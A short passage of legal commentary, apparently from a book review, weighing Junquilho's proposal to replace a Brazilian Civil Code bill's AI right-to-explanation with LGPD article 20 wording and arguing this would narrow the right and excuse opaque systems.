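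One of her suggestions is hard to reconcile with the book. The Civil Code bill would give people who interact with an AI system, or are harmed by one, a right to know broadly how it works and what criteria it applies when it directly influences their exercise of rights. Junquilho proposed using the wording of article 20 of the LGPD instead, which she had criticised as imprecise, with allowances for the level of risk and technical feasibility. Article 20 covers only fully automated decisions, so her change, taken literally, would remove the right from a litigant whose appeal was sorted by a program and briefly checked by a clerk.

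Slides are terse, and she may only have wanted Brazil's laws to use the same terms. But an exception for technical feasibility would excuse the systems that are hardest to explain, as it does in Resolution 615.
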